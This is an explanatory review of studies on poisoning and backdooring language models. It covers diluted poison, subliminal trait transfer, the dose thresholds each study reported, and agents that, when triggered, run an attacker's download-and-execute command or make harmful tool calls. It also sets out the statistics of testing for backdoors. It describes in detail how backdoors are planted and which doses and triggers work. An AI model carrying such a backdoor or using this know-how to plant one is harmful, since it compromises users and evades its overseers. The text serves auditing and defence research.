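| Shape | Bound at lower doses | Bound at higher doses |
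|---|---|---|
| Proportional | Shrinks in proportion | Grows in proportion |
| Threshold | Same bound | None |
| Saturating | Same bound, with no reduction | Grows at most in proportion |
| Rising then falling | None, unless the tested dose is below the peak | None, unless the tested dose is past the peak |

A tester with a single null result can't tell which row applies. That also depends on what stays constant as the dose changes. Adding poisoned examples to a fixed amount of clean data can produce a differently shaped curve from replacing clean examples with poisoned ones.

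### Poison that works only when diluted

Clarke and colleagues call it homeopathic learning when clean data makes poison more effective. In their main experiment, the teacher was Qwen3-8B, instructed to answer only in German. It continued lists of numbers, as in the owl experiment by Cloud and colleagues, for prompts that gave the user's name as Michael. The same model without the instruction wrote the clean lists, for users with other names or none. The researchers fine-tuned students for ten epochs with LoRA, then asked each ten everyday questions, five times each, with the name Michael and without it.

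Students trained on 5,000 poisoned examples alone never answered in German. When 100,000 clean examples were added to the same 5,000, the students answered Michael in German 72.0% of the time and still answered everyone else in English. The extra training steps don't explain this, because students trained on only the 5,000 poisoned examples for the same number of steps stayed at 0%. Students trained on 100,000 poisoned examples without clean data never exceeded 4.0%.

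In another experiment, the researchers kept the dataset at 30,000 examples and varied the share of poison. The rate of German answers was 0% with no poison, peaked at 58.7% with 30% poison, and returned to 0% when all the data was poisoned. A second, independent set of runs had the same shape but a lower peak of 46.0%, with 35% poison. The peak was 27.3% for teachers that answered in Spanish and 32.7% for those that answered in French.

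The zero rate at 100% poison comes from 150 answers across three runs. The upper bound on the true rate is 2.0% if the answers are independent, or 26% if each of the ten questions counts as one observation. Both bounds are reasonable for that dose, and the rate at 30% poison was far above either. An auditor who trains a model only on the suspicious part of a dataset would be testing at the dose where this effect disappears.

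The effect depends on the trigger. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from all the examples in nine settings, the rate fell to 0% in every one, including some where it had been above 90%. The effect also requires a minimum amount of poison. With clean data fixed at 100,000 examples, the rate of German answers from Qwen students rose with the dose, from 0% after training on 400 poisoned examples to 18.0% after 500 and 70.0% after 1,500.

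Adding enough clean data can nearly eliminate the effect. With 500 poisoned examples, two runs reached peak rates of 10% and 24% with 25,000 clean examples, but only 0% and 2% with 200,000. The decline began at about the point where batches averaged fewer than one poisoned example. The kind of clean data also matters. Replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions and answers gave a rate of 0%, but replacing only half of them left some of the effect.

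Three further experiments don't involve subliminal learning:

| Planted behaviour | Poison | Rate without clean data | Rate with clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen adopts a 19th-century persona | 600 archaic bird names | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Qwen gives misaligned answers | Answers that game a grading rule | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| An image classifier reads marked digits as 7 | 500 mislabelled digits | 9.8% | 60.5% |

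The persona figures are probably too high, because when the researchers checked 220 answers from Gemma students that the judging model had scored as 19th-century, their main rater found a coherent persona in only 55.5%. The misalignment experiment kept the dataset at 970 examples, and the higher rate came from mixtures with 20% and 27% poison. Its trigger was a system prompt with the instruction to do whatever passes the grading script. Under an ordinary assistant prompt, the rate stayed close to the untrained model's 4.3%. The classifier result is the most reliable of the three because it used 20 runs per setting and no judging model. Adding clean examples of other digits lowered the rate to 6.2%, so extra data alone did not cause the effect.

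Not every kind of poison behaves like this. Students trained on risky financial advice with no clean data became broadly misaligned. When the researchers attached a trigger and added clean instructions, the misalignment appeared only on prompts with the trigger. Apart from the digit classifier, all these experiments fine-tuned small models on datasets built for the purpose. Nobody has shown homeopathic learning in pretraining or in the full fine-tuning of a large model.

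### A regression account of dilution

Every poisoned list contains both the number task and the name Michael, so the poisoned data alone can't establish which of the two goes with German. Clarke and colleagues model this with ridge regression, which fits a weight to each feature and penalises large weights. They assume that the network represents the task much more strongly than a name. A small weight on the task can then account for the German answers, whereas the name would need a larger one, so the penalty favours the task. The student therefore answers everyday questions in English, because they don't involve number lists. Clean examples contain the task without German answers, so including them makes the name the better explanation.

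In this model, the student shows a fraction L of the teacher's trait on questions that contain the trigger:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c)).

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for the same prompts without the trigger. The constants a and c express the penalties on the task and the trigger as equivalent numbers of trait-free examples, with a much smaller than c. With Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples give L = 3.2% on their own and 76% with 100,000 closely matched clean examples.

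For low doses with plenty of clean data, L is roughly n_p/c, so the formula predicts a proportional effect with no threshold. L is 21% for 400 poisoned examples and 25% for 500, but the effect measured in the students rose from 0% to 18.0%. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the behaviour appears only once L is high enough. Their measurements of the network's internal activations give this some support. A student trained on 100,000 poisoned examples alone never answered in German, but its activations had shifted slightly in the direction associated with German. On prompts from Michael, the shift was about a sixth as large as in a student trained on the mixture.

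The formula fits the overall shapes better than the details. With q = 1, the peak in a dataset of fixed size should be at 50% poison. Peaks at 30% and 35% imply values of q around 0.2 to 0.3, which seems low for clean lists in the same format. The formula also predicts that L stays near zero for any amount of undiluted poison, but Gemma learned to answer in German from 50,000 undiluted examples. More data of both kinds should increase the effect, but in an experiment with a misaligned teacher the rate fell from 70% with about 4,700 poisoned examples in 100,000 to 26% with 150,000 of each kind. Clarke and colleagues present the model as a simplified hypothesis.

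### A solvable theory of general damage

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, study how poison damages a model's general performance, not whether it plants a behaviour. They measure the damage as Δ, the relative increase in perplexity on clean text compared with a control model. Perplexity is higher when a model predicts text less well. In their pretraining runs, Δ was approximately C × ε^a, where ε is the poison's share of the data. The exponent a was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and training time.

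Ordinary smooth optimisation would give an exponent of 2. If training on clean data finds the weights with the lowest loss, adding a small share ε of poison moves those weights by a distance proportional to ε. The clean loss is flat at its lowest point, so the damage grows with the square of that distance, or ε². Halder and colleagues prove that a fractional exponent requires a break in this smoothness.

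They obtain one in a linear regression model that they can solve exactly. The sizes of its clean examples are heavy-tailed, with the chance that a size exceeds t equal to t^(−q), so a smaller q means more extreme examples. (This q is unrelated to the one in the ridge-regression formula.) Each example carries information about only one parameter, and the learner caps each example's influence at τ. A higher cap keeps more of the information in rare, large clean examples but lets poisoned labels influence the fit more. The theory assumes the best possible cap for each dose.

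The result depends on how much data there is per parameter. If the ratio of parameters to examples stays fixed, each parameter has only a few clean examples, and a single poisoned one can shift it by an amount proportional to τ. The share of parameters hit in this way is proportional to ε, so the damage is

K τ^(−q) + C ε τ²,

which at the best cap is proportional to ε^(q/(q+2)). With ample data, every parameter receives many examples of both kinds. The poison then shifts each parameter by only about ετ, and the damage at the best cap is proportional to ε^(2−2/q).

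| Setting | Exponent | Damage after a hundredfold cut in dose |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth optimisation | 2 | 1/10,000 |
| Ample data, q = 4 | 1.5 | 1/1,000 |
| Ample data, q = 2 | 1 | 1/100 |
| Fixed ratio, q = 4 | 0.67 | 1/22 |
| Fixed ratio, q = 2 | 0.5 | 1/10 |

With a fixed ratio, the exponent is below 1 for every value of q, so the damage falls more slowly than the dose, and a bound scaled down in proportion to the dose would be too small. A power law fitted at moderate doses may also fail at lower ones. Halder and colleagues expect the law they observed in language models to hold only while ε is at least about as large as the ratio of effective parameters to effective data. At smaller doses the fixed-ratio exponent could apply instead, and for q = 2 the damage would then be greater than the fitted law predicts.

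Simulations of the regression model match both exponents for q between 1.5 and 4. Applying the theory to language models requires further assumptions, chiefly that limited training time acts like the cap on influence. Halder and colleagues checked for the required heavy tail in a model with 168 million parameters, but left very small doses for future experiments. Their pretraining runs used larger shares of poison than backdoor studies do. The theory also doesn't limit how strong a backdoor can be, because a backdoored model can predict ordinary text as well as a clean one.

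### Noise and the data needs of subliminal learning

Demonstrations of subliminal learning usually need tens of thousands of examples. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, asked whether smaller datasets contain too little information about the teacher's trait or too much noise. They gave the teacher its trait, a preference for an animal such as the cat, by adding a fixed steering vector to its internal activations. They then trained a steering vector for the student, starting from zero, on the teacher's number sequences. Because they knew the teacher's vector, they could directly measure how closely the student's vector matched its direction.

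They compared training the student on tokens sampled from the teacher with training it on the probabilities the teacher assigned to every possible next token. A few hundred sequences were enough for near-perfect recovery with full probabilities, while recovery with sampled tokens was still well short of that after tens of thousands. The small datasets therefore contained enough information, and the randomness of the sampled tokens was what limited recovery.

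Chen and colleagues treat learning as an inverse problem, in which the student works back from the number sequences to the vector that shaped them. Some directions of the vector affect the teacher's numbers strongly and others hardly at all. After k updates at learning rate η, the student recovers a fraction 1 − (1 − ηλ)^k of the trait in a direction of strength λ. It therefore learns the strong directions first. The weak ones take many more updates, which also amplify the noise towards a variance of 1/(Nλ) for N training tokens. More data reduces this noise, but further passes over the same data don't.

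Each dataset size therefore has a best point to stop training. The error was lowest after 100 updates with 500 sequences of sampled tokens, and after 880 updates with 8,000 sequences. When the researchers continued training on the 500 sequences for 1,000 updates, the error rose to 2.76, on a scale where a student that has learned nothing scores 1. Sampling new replies to the same 500 prompts worked as well as adding new prompts.

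On this account, the trait should fade gradually at low doses, with no sharp threshold. A null result after long training on a small dataset may partly reflect accumulated noise, and a student that stopped earlier could show more of the trait. A null result from training on sampled tokens also wouldn't rule out the trait appearing when a developer trains on the teacher's full probabilities. Chen and colleagues tested five animal preferences in two models, always using steering vectors and never mixing in clean data. They haven't tested whether noise also explains how much data LoRA or full fine-tuning needs.

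Some results from Clarke and colleagues bear on this, although they didn't design them as a test of it. Gemma students that saw 15,000 undiluted poisoned examples 50 times each never answered in German. Students that saw 75,000 examples ten times each, also 750,000 exposures in total, averaged 52%. Fresh examples made less difference when clean data was mixed in. Qwen students averaged 84.0% after one pass over 50,000 poisoned and a million clean examples, and 72.0% and 76.7% in two sets of runs that made ten passes over a tenth as much data. With three runs in each group, that gap could easily be chance.

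## The thresholds that earlier studies report

Many poisoning studies report a threshold, the lowest dose at which the planted behaviour appeared. Souly and colleagues, for example, backdoored models of every size they tried with 250 documents. A developer who suspects a small amount of poison in a dataset could easily treat a threshold as a safe limit, below which the poison does nothing. Whether that is reasonable depends on how the researchers found it: what behaviour they tried to plant, how many models they trained at each dose, what they counted as success, and which lower doses failed.

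### Pretraining, from 5% to 250 documents

Early estimates of how much poisoned data an attack on a large language model needs were high. Developers train chatbots to be helpful and harmless using preference data, which records which answers people prefer. In 2023, Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr needed to poison about 5% of this data to plant a backdoor that survived the rest of training and made the model comply with harmful requests. Souly and colleagues also cite early work by Wan and colleagues, who found that 100 poisoned examples during fine-tuning were enough to give chosen words and phrases negative associations.

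Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, studied the poisoning of pretraining datasets, which are too large to check by hand. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then fine-tuned them into chatbots on clean data. They counted an attack as persistent if it measurably affected the finished chatbot, compared with an unpoisoned one.

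The study tested four behaviours, each with 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, and three persisted. Some models produced gibberish for up to 100% of prompts that contained a trigger. Models trained to repeat their prompt when triggered leaked more of it than a hand-written attack could extract from clean models, except at the smallest size. The third behaviour, a consistent lean towards a chosen product or a false factual claim, needed no trigger.

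Poisoning failed to plant the fourth behaviour, complying with harmful requests after a trigger. The poisoned models gave no more unsafe answers than the clean ones. The poison still affected them, because the trigger often made their output break down. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models with so little pretraining could not write the coherent answers this behaviour requires, and that planting it may take a larger dose of poison.

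Zhang and colleagues tested only the gibberish attack at doses below 0.1%. It was clearly effective from 0.001% upwards, and 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%. At 0.0001%, or one token in a million, it did not clearly work. They tried prompt repetition and false beliefs only at 0.1%, so the minimum effective dose for those attacks could be far lower. Their main text describes no repeat runs with different seeds.

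Souly and colleagues tested the gibberish attack with a set number of poisoned documents rather than a set share of the training data. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using a computing budget well. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much data, for eight settings in all. In each setting, they used doses of 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents and trained three models per dose with different random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

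The researchers scored each model by adding the trigger to 300 test prompts and measuring how much the perplexity of its output rose. They counted an average rise of more than 50 as a successful attack, since the text was then noticeably degraded. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, all the models ended with an average rise above 200. With 100 poisoned documents, none of the 24 models had a working backdoor.

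The two studies agree more closely when their thresholds are both counted in tokens. The results of Zhang and colleagues put the threshold between 0.0001% and 0.001% of a 100-billion-token dataset, or between 100,000 and 1 million tokens. The threshold that Souly and colleagues found converts to between 168,000 and 420,000 tokens. The match is only rough, because one team tested finished chatbots and the other tested models straight after pretraining.

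The number of poisoned examples needed can be much larger for a different behaviour. Souly and colleagues planted their English-to-German backdoor by resuming the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. The attack worked well after four fully poisoned batches, or about 4,100 examples. Packing the poison into so few batches raises the number required, so this isn't a clean comparison with 250 documents, but it doesn't support treating 250 as a general constant.

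### Fine-tuning

Thresholds in fine-tuning are often lower. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, with between 1,000 and 100,000 examples of ordinary data. They trained five models for each combination of doses and plotted the median. They then searched for a simple formula to fit the attack success rate and arrived at

ASR = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β),

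where n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. Solving it for β gives the dose needed to reach a chosen success rate:

| Success rate required | Poisoned examples among 1,000 | Poisoned examples among 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 11 |
| 50% | 17 | 20 |
| 80% | 30 | 34 |

Making the dataset a hundred times larger adds three or four poisoned examples to the threshold, while raising the required success rate from 10% to 80% adds more than 20. The curve levels off at 86%, so a study that set the required rate at 90% might find no threshold. Individual models can score above the curve, and one trained with 100 poisoned examples complied with 96% of triggered requests.

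The formula also has no dose at which the effect begins. It gives a success rate of about 0.5% for two poisoned examples in 1,000 and 3% for five. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit the same data, so these small values are not measurements. But they show that data summarised as a threshold can fit a smooth rise equally well.

The same team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German after a trigger, with one to three runs for each number of poisoned examples. The success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, had a much larger effect than dataset size. In datasets of 1,000 examples, reducing the learning rate to a sixteenth of its highest value raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

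The order of the data mattered too. When the poisoned examples came at the end of Llama's fine-tuning, 100 were enough but 20 were not. The model needed fewer poisoned examples when it had first trained on fewer clean ones. So the number of poisoned examples doesn't determine the outcome on its own, even for a fixed model and behaviour. Souly and colleagues have no firm explanation for the effect of data order.

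In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) needed far more examples to backdoor an agent, a model that acts by calling software tools. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to add a harmful tool call once the date in its instructions reached a certain year. Across 161 training runs, they varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. They counted a run as a success if the model made the harmful call in at least 90% of triggered conversations.

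No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met that standard, even when nearly half of the data was poisoned. Success became common with about 1,000 or more poisoned examples. Near the boundary, the result depended on the seed. In one setting, four runs had success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7%. Their final training losses differed by less than 0.007, so the loss did not indicate which models had acquired the backdoor.

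*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports separate thresholds for a backdoor that works occasionally, half the time and almost always. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the backdoor needed a poisoning dose of 4.2% to work reliably, and results varied widely in a range of doses below that. The threshold for reliable success was lower in a model with 7 billion parameters.

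### Agents poisoned in pretraining

*SilentCall* gave the attacker full control of fine-tuning. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026) instead tested whether poison in pretraining could still affect an agent after extensive clean training. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, then put them all through supervised fine-tuning, training on preference data and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

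The planted behaviour was to run a command that downloads and executes an attacker's script. The two triggers were a rare string of characters and an ordinary-looking file path. At the main dose of 0.1%, the researchers trained three models for each combination of model size and trigger. The table gives the average success rate at the end of training, with the lowest and highest runs in brackets. A prompt counts as a success if any of 32 replies to it contains the command.

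| Parameters | File path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6%) | 2.1% (0.0–3.6%) |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5%) | 4.0% (0.3–9.4%) |
| 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7%) | 10.5% (3.8–20.0%) |

The success rate rises with model size for both triggers. With the smallest model, one run in each group had a success rate of 0.5% or less, so a researcher who trained only that model could have recorded that a dose of 0.1% fails.

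Results also depend on when in training the model is tested. Straight after pretraining, success rates for the three largest models with the file-path trigger ranged from 1.3% to 85.0%. After supervised fine-tuning, all three were above 83%. The researchers explain that the pretrained model has not yet learned the conversation format the test uses. A tester who examined the model with the lowest rate before fine-tuning would have seen very little sign of a backdoor that was already there.

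Later training can also weaken a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues trained their German-switching Pythia models to answer German questions in English, the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero. They didn't test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive the training that turns a model into a chatbot, so its 250-document threshold applies only to pretrained models.

As a control, the agent researchers ran the whole process without poison, once for each model size. The clean models never produced the command at any stage. Even a handful of occurrences in a poisoned model points to the poison, because the command has to contain the attacker's web address, which a clean model has practically no way of producing. One control run per size would be weak evidence for a behaviour that varies between clean models, such as an animal preference.

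Tests at lower doses used only one run each. Some models had smaller datasets than in the main experiment, in proportion to their size. These are the success rates at the end of training:

| Model and trigger | 250 documents | 2,500 documents | 50,000 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, rare string | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 0.6 billion, file path | 0.0% | 0.0% | not tested |
| 1.7 billion, rare string | 0.0% | not tested | 20.8% |
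| 1.7 billion, file path | 0.0% | 0.0% | not tested |
| 4 billion, rare string | not tested | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| 4 billion, file path | 0.0% | not tested | not tested |

Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents reliably made models produce gibberish, but the same number had no visible effect in any of these five runs. Running a specific command is harder to learn than producing random text, and the test came after much more clean training. Either could explain the difference.

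The numbers don't rise steadily with the dose. The 4-billion-parameter model did slightly better with 2,500 documents than with 50,000, which the researchers attribute to chance. The 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 20.8% with 50,000 documents, while the three runs at the main dose, which used about ten times as many documents in a larger dataset, reached at most 9.4%. Because most doses were tested only once, the table can't establish a threshold. It does show that 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the data, can leave a weak backdoor in a finished agent.

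### Subliminal learning

Vir and Bhatnagar (2025), in *Subliminal Corruption*, looked for a threshold in subliminal learning using GPT-2, a small model from 2019. They trained one copy to be sycophantic, meaning it agreed with users' false statements, and had it write lists of numbers. They trained another copy, the student, to correct such statements, then fine-tuned it on 100, 250, 500, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 or 8,000 of the lists. They defined the breaking point as the smallest number of lists at which the student's rate of sycophancy exceeded the original GPT-2's by 5%.

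Sycophancy jumped by more than 50 percentage points, to about 94%, when the dose reached about 250 lists. At higher doses it stayed within roughly ten points of that level. Vir and Bhatnagar describe this as a sharp phase transition, but the evidence that sycophancy stays flat before the jump comes from only one dose, 100 lists. They report no repeat runs.

The size of the jump is also surprising. The teacher's rate was just over 90%, so 250 lists of numbers would have made the student about as sycophantic as its teacher, whereas Gemma students in the experiments by Clarke and colleagues showed no trace of their teacher's German after 15,000 lists. A small sentence-comparison model did the scoring, and it may have misjudged the output of a GPT-2 that had just been trained on numbers. Vir and Bhatnagar also trained control students on lists from the original GPT-2. Comparing the poisoned students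 with these controls at each dose would have been a better basis for the breaking point than comparing them with a model that had no such training.

Even a solid result for GPT-2 would be weak evidence about other models. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that the usual method, in which a prompt gives the teacher its preference, produced meaningful transfer in only one of four models. The method failed when the trait was a whole statement instead of a single concept.

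Clean data can weaken the transfer of such preferences. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, trained Qwen2.5-7B students on 10,000 number lists from a teacher with a preference for cats, dogs, eagles or owls. They then replaced part of the data with random numbers or with lists from a teacher without that preference. The students' preference for the animal grew with the share of lists from the biased teacher. In homeopathic learning, by contrast, clean data strengthened a German backdoor that had a trigger.

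Because the total stayed at 10,000, cutting the share of biased lists also cut their number, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Hu and colleagues also chose the learning rate that worked best for undiluted data and used it for all the mixtures. A different rate might have produced the preference with fewer biased lists.

They also looked for the trait by analysing the dataset instead of a student. Their method, SALVE, searches for a system prompt under which the original model would have been likely to write the data. On undiluted lists, it found a prompt that named the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts. On diluted lists, its prompts began to name the animal at about the same share of biased lists at which the students' preference began to rise.

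With other models, the two measures disagreed. Llama students learned almost nothing from their teacher's lists, yet SALVE could still recover the animal from the data. When Hu and colleagues changed how they trained the students, for example by updating only the part of the network that represents input tokens, the Llama students acquired the preference too. The standard procedure had therefore returned a null result on undiluted data that contained a recoverable trait.

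### What three failed runs exclude

A threshold is the lowest dose at which one readout crossed one criterion. To see how much a failed dose contributes, let q be the probability that a training run at that dose ends with a working backdoor. If the runs are independent, the exact bound for clean replies works for failed runs too, and three failures give a 95% upper bound of

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/3) = 63%.

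Souly and colleagues trained three 13-billion-parameter models with 100 poisoned documents each, and none acquired the backdoor. These three failures rule out only a success rate above 63% for that dose. If 100 documents were enough to backdoor half of all such models, three runs would still all fail one time in eight.

For 100 documents, the eight settings together give 24 failures, which puts an upper bound of 11.7% on the average probability of success across the settings. The probability could still be higher for a particular model size. For 250 documents, if all 24 runs succeed, the same calculation gives an average probability of at least 88%. The evidence that 250 documents are usually enough is therefore about as strong as the evidence that 100 are usually too few.

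Many studies rely on far fewer training runs. One run in which the backdoor fails to take hold excludes only success probabilities above 95%, and five such runs exclude only those above 45%. Researchers would need 59 runs without a success to show that a dose plants the backdoor in fewer than 5% of runs. That is feasible when fine-tuning a small model, but hardly when pretraining one with 13 billion parameters.

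The threshold that a study reports also depends on how many runs the researchers do at each dose and how many of those must succeed. Suppose a dose works in 30% of runs. If the researchers train one model at that dose, they have a 30% chance of recording the dose as sufficient. If they train three, the chance is 66% when at least one must succeed and 3% when all three must.

### Dose grids, criteria and power

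Researchers can only find thresholds among the doses they try. Souly and colleagues tested nothing between 100 and 250 documents, so 101 might have been enough. Zhang and colleagues spaced their doses a factor of ten apart. In the agent experiments, the gap between 2,500 and 50,000 documents is a factor of 20. Testing more doses in between could lower the smallest successful dose but, barring chance variation, could not raise it.

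The criterion for a successful attack determines how large an effect can occur below the reported threshold. In the experiments by Pallakonda and colleagues, a model that made the harmful call in 23% of triggered conversations counted as a failed attack. The gibberish criterion can also miss a backdoor that works only some of the time. Suppose a backdoor that always worked would raise perplexity by 200. A model that produced gibberish after one trigger in five would then show an average rise of 40, below the required 50, and would count as having no backdoor.

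A loose criterion has the opposite problem, because applying it reliably takes a large test. The original GPT-2's sycophancy rate seems to have been around 40%. If so, a test would need about 1,500 independent replies per model for an 80% chance of detecting a rise of five percentage points. A smaller test would often miss such a rise at low doses and place the breaking point too high. Sometimes the measured rise would also cross the 5% line by chance, and the test would place the breaking point too low.

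A test with low statistical power could have missed the behaviour planted in the agent with 2,500 poisoned documents, which produced the attacker's command in 0.07% of its replies to triggered prompts. The researchers detected it because they drew 32 replies to each of 1,000 prompts. With one reply per prompt, they would have had about a 50% chance of seeing no occurrences, and might have reported that 2,500 documents were too few to plant the behaviour.

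### Enough to plant it, or too little to matter

Examples are enough to show that 250 documents can backdoor a model, and Souly and colleagues supply 24. No number of failures with one kind of poison can show that fewer documents are harmless, because that claim covers every behaviour an attacker might choose, every way of writing the poison and every training recipe. It also covers effects too weak to meet a study's criterion but strong enough to do damage.

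*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, for example, tested two ways of writing the poison, each at 0.1% of the data. In the largest model with the file-path trigger, one version had a final success rate of 92.7% and the other 3.2%. With the rare-string trigger, the rates were 10.5% and 0.0%. Anyone who had tried only the weaker version with the rare string would have concluded that 0.1% was too little, and would have had three runs at each model size to support that conclusion.

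A developer's training choices can also change the threshold. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, changing the learning rate alone shifted the threshold more than fourfold. Model size matters in some experiments, and the models in these studies have at most 13 billion parameters, except GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose size OpenAI has not published. Zhang found in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* that reinforcement learning on clean data can also revive a backdoor that seemed absent. A dose of poisoned data that fails under one training recipe may therefore work after the developer changes the recipe.

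A backdoor can also do serious harm while falling far short of a study's criterion for success. If an agent runs an attacker's command in 0.07% of triggered replies, just one of those replies could compromise a user's machine. Under the criterion that Pallakonda and colleagues used, this attack would clearly count as a failure.

To argue that a dose is too small to matter, a developer would need a null bound at that dose, based on enough training runs, and a margin for acceptable harm set in advance. These studies were designed to find the smallest dose that works, not to provide such a bound, and their results are best read as upper limits on that dose. Failed attempts cannot raise these limits, however many there are, but later work can lower them by finding a more effective poison or a more susceptible model.

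The table lists the reported thresholds and the failed doses below them. The last column gives the 95% upper bound on the probability that a training run at the failed dose would meet the study's own criterion.

| Study and behaviour | Model and stage tested | Runs per dose | Criterion for success | Lowest successful dose | Highest failed dose below it | Success probability not excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
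| Souly and colleagues: gibberish | 600 million to 13 billion parameters, after pretraining | 3 per setting | Perplexity rises by more than 50 | 250 documents | 100 documents | 63% per setting, 12% on average |
| Souly and colleagues: answers in German | GPT-3.5 Turbo, after fine-tuning | 1 to 3 | More than 80% of triggered replies | 50–90 examples | Just below that range | 63% or more |
| Zhang and colleagues: gibberish | 604 million to 7 billion parameters, finished chatbot | 1 per size | Clear effect compared with a clean model | 0.001% of tokens | 0.0001% | 95% per size |
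| Zhang and colleagues: prompt repetition, false beliefs | Same | 1 per size | Measurable effect compared with a clean model | 0.1% | None tried | No bound |
| Zhang and colleagues: harmful compliance | Same | 1 per size | Same | None | 0.1% | 95% per size |
| *Agentic Backdoors*: attacker's command, rare string | 4 billion parameters, finished agent | 3 at 0.1%, 1 at lower doses | Any occurrence | 2,500 documents | None tried | No bound |
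| *Agentic Backdoors*: attacker's command, file path | Same | 3 at 0.1%, 1 at the lower dose | Any occurrence | 0.1% of tokens | 250 documents | 95% |
| Pallakonda and colleagues: harmful tool call | 4 billion parameters, after fine-tuning | 4 near the threshold | At least 90% of triggered conversations | About 750–1,000 examples | Below 750 | 53% where four runs failed |
| Vir and Bhatnagar: sycophancy | GPT-2, after fine-tuning | 1 | 5% above the original model | 250 examples | 100 examples | 95% |

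## How the choice of readout sets the bound

The same trained model can pass one test and fail another, because different readouts measure different quantities. Testers can sample one reply per prompt and have a fixed rule or a judge score it. They can sample many replies per prompt and count a success if any reply shows the behaviour. They can also read the probabilities the model assigns to particular tokens, which needs no sampling, or record its activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes a prompt. A null bound applies only to the quantity the tester measured. Converting it to another readout often requires information the test didn't collect.

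### Any success in k replies

Suppose a model shows a behaviour in a fraction p of its replies to a prompt. If the replies are independent, the chance that at least one of k replies shows it is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

A behaviour that appears in 1% of replies has a 27.5% chance of appearing at least once in 32 independent replies. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) criticises a published comparison of two attacks on chatbots, in which one score came from a single reply per prompt and the other from the best of 392. Over 392 replies, a 1% rate becomes 98%, so the gap between the two scores is weak evidence of which attack works better.

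| Rate per reply | Any of 32 | Any of 392 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.32% | 3.8% |
| 0.1% | 3.2% | 32% |
| 1% | 27.5% | 98% |
| 5% | 81% | Almost 100% |

The table assumes that every prompt has the same rate, but real prompts differ. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled two chat models under 49 different settings. The success rate for single replies stayed near 20% under most settings, but the any-of-49 rate rose as the sampling became more random. Many prompts that had almost never succeeded now succeeded occasionally, so more prompts had at least one success. Others succeeded less often, which left the average unchanged.

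*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* reports a 92.7% success rate, counting a prompt as a success if the attacker's command appeared in at least one of 32 replies. With that scoring, the command could have appeared in anywhere from 2.9% of all replies (one per successful prompt) to 92.7% (every reply to those prompts). If every prompt were equally likely to produce the command, it would have appeared in about 7.9% of replies. In the 4-billion-parameter model with 2,500 poisoned documents, the success rate per prompt was twenty times the rate per reply.

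A null result is easier to convert into a rate per reply. If none of 1,000 independent prompts produces the behaviour in 32 replies, the any-of-32 rate is at most 0.30%. The rate per reply can't be higher than that, however correlated the replies to a prompt are. If all 32,000 replies were independent, the bound per reply would be 0.009%.

### When the judge makes mistakes

A simple rule is enough to recognise an attacker's web address. For open-ended behaviour such as bias or bad advice, testers usually ask another language model to judge the replies. The judge's sensitivity, s, is the share of true cases that it catches, and its false-positive rate, f, is the share of harmless replies that it flags. If the true rate is θ, then

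observed rate = s × θ + f × (1 − θ).

If the judge never raises a false alarm and catches 80% of cases, a bound of 0.30% from a clean sample rises to 0.30%/0.8, or about 0.38%. However, the tester also has to estimate the 80%, using a calibration set of replies that people have labelled too. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends intervals that reflect the uncertainty in both the test sample and the calibration set. If the judge caught 40 of 50 confirmed cases in the calibration set, its sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 66%. With a 2.5% risk of error allowed for each sample, the bound for 1,000 clean replies rises to 0.56%.

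False positives weaken the test more, because they create a background rate for a behaviour that clean models never show. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of replies and catches 80% of true cases, a comparison with 1,000 control replies can reliably detect only rates of about 2.1% or higher, compared with 0.16% without the background. Any-of-32 scoring makes this worse, because a judge with a 1% false-positive rate would flag at least one reply for 27.5% of prompts even if the model were clean.

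Solving the equation for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out for language-model judges:

θ = (observed rate − f) / (s − f).

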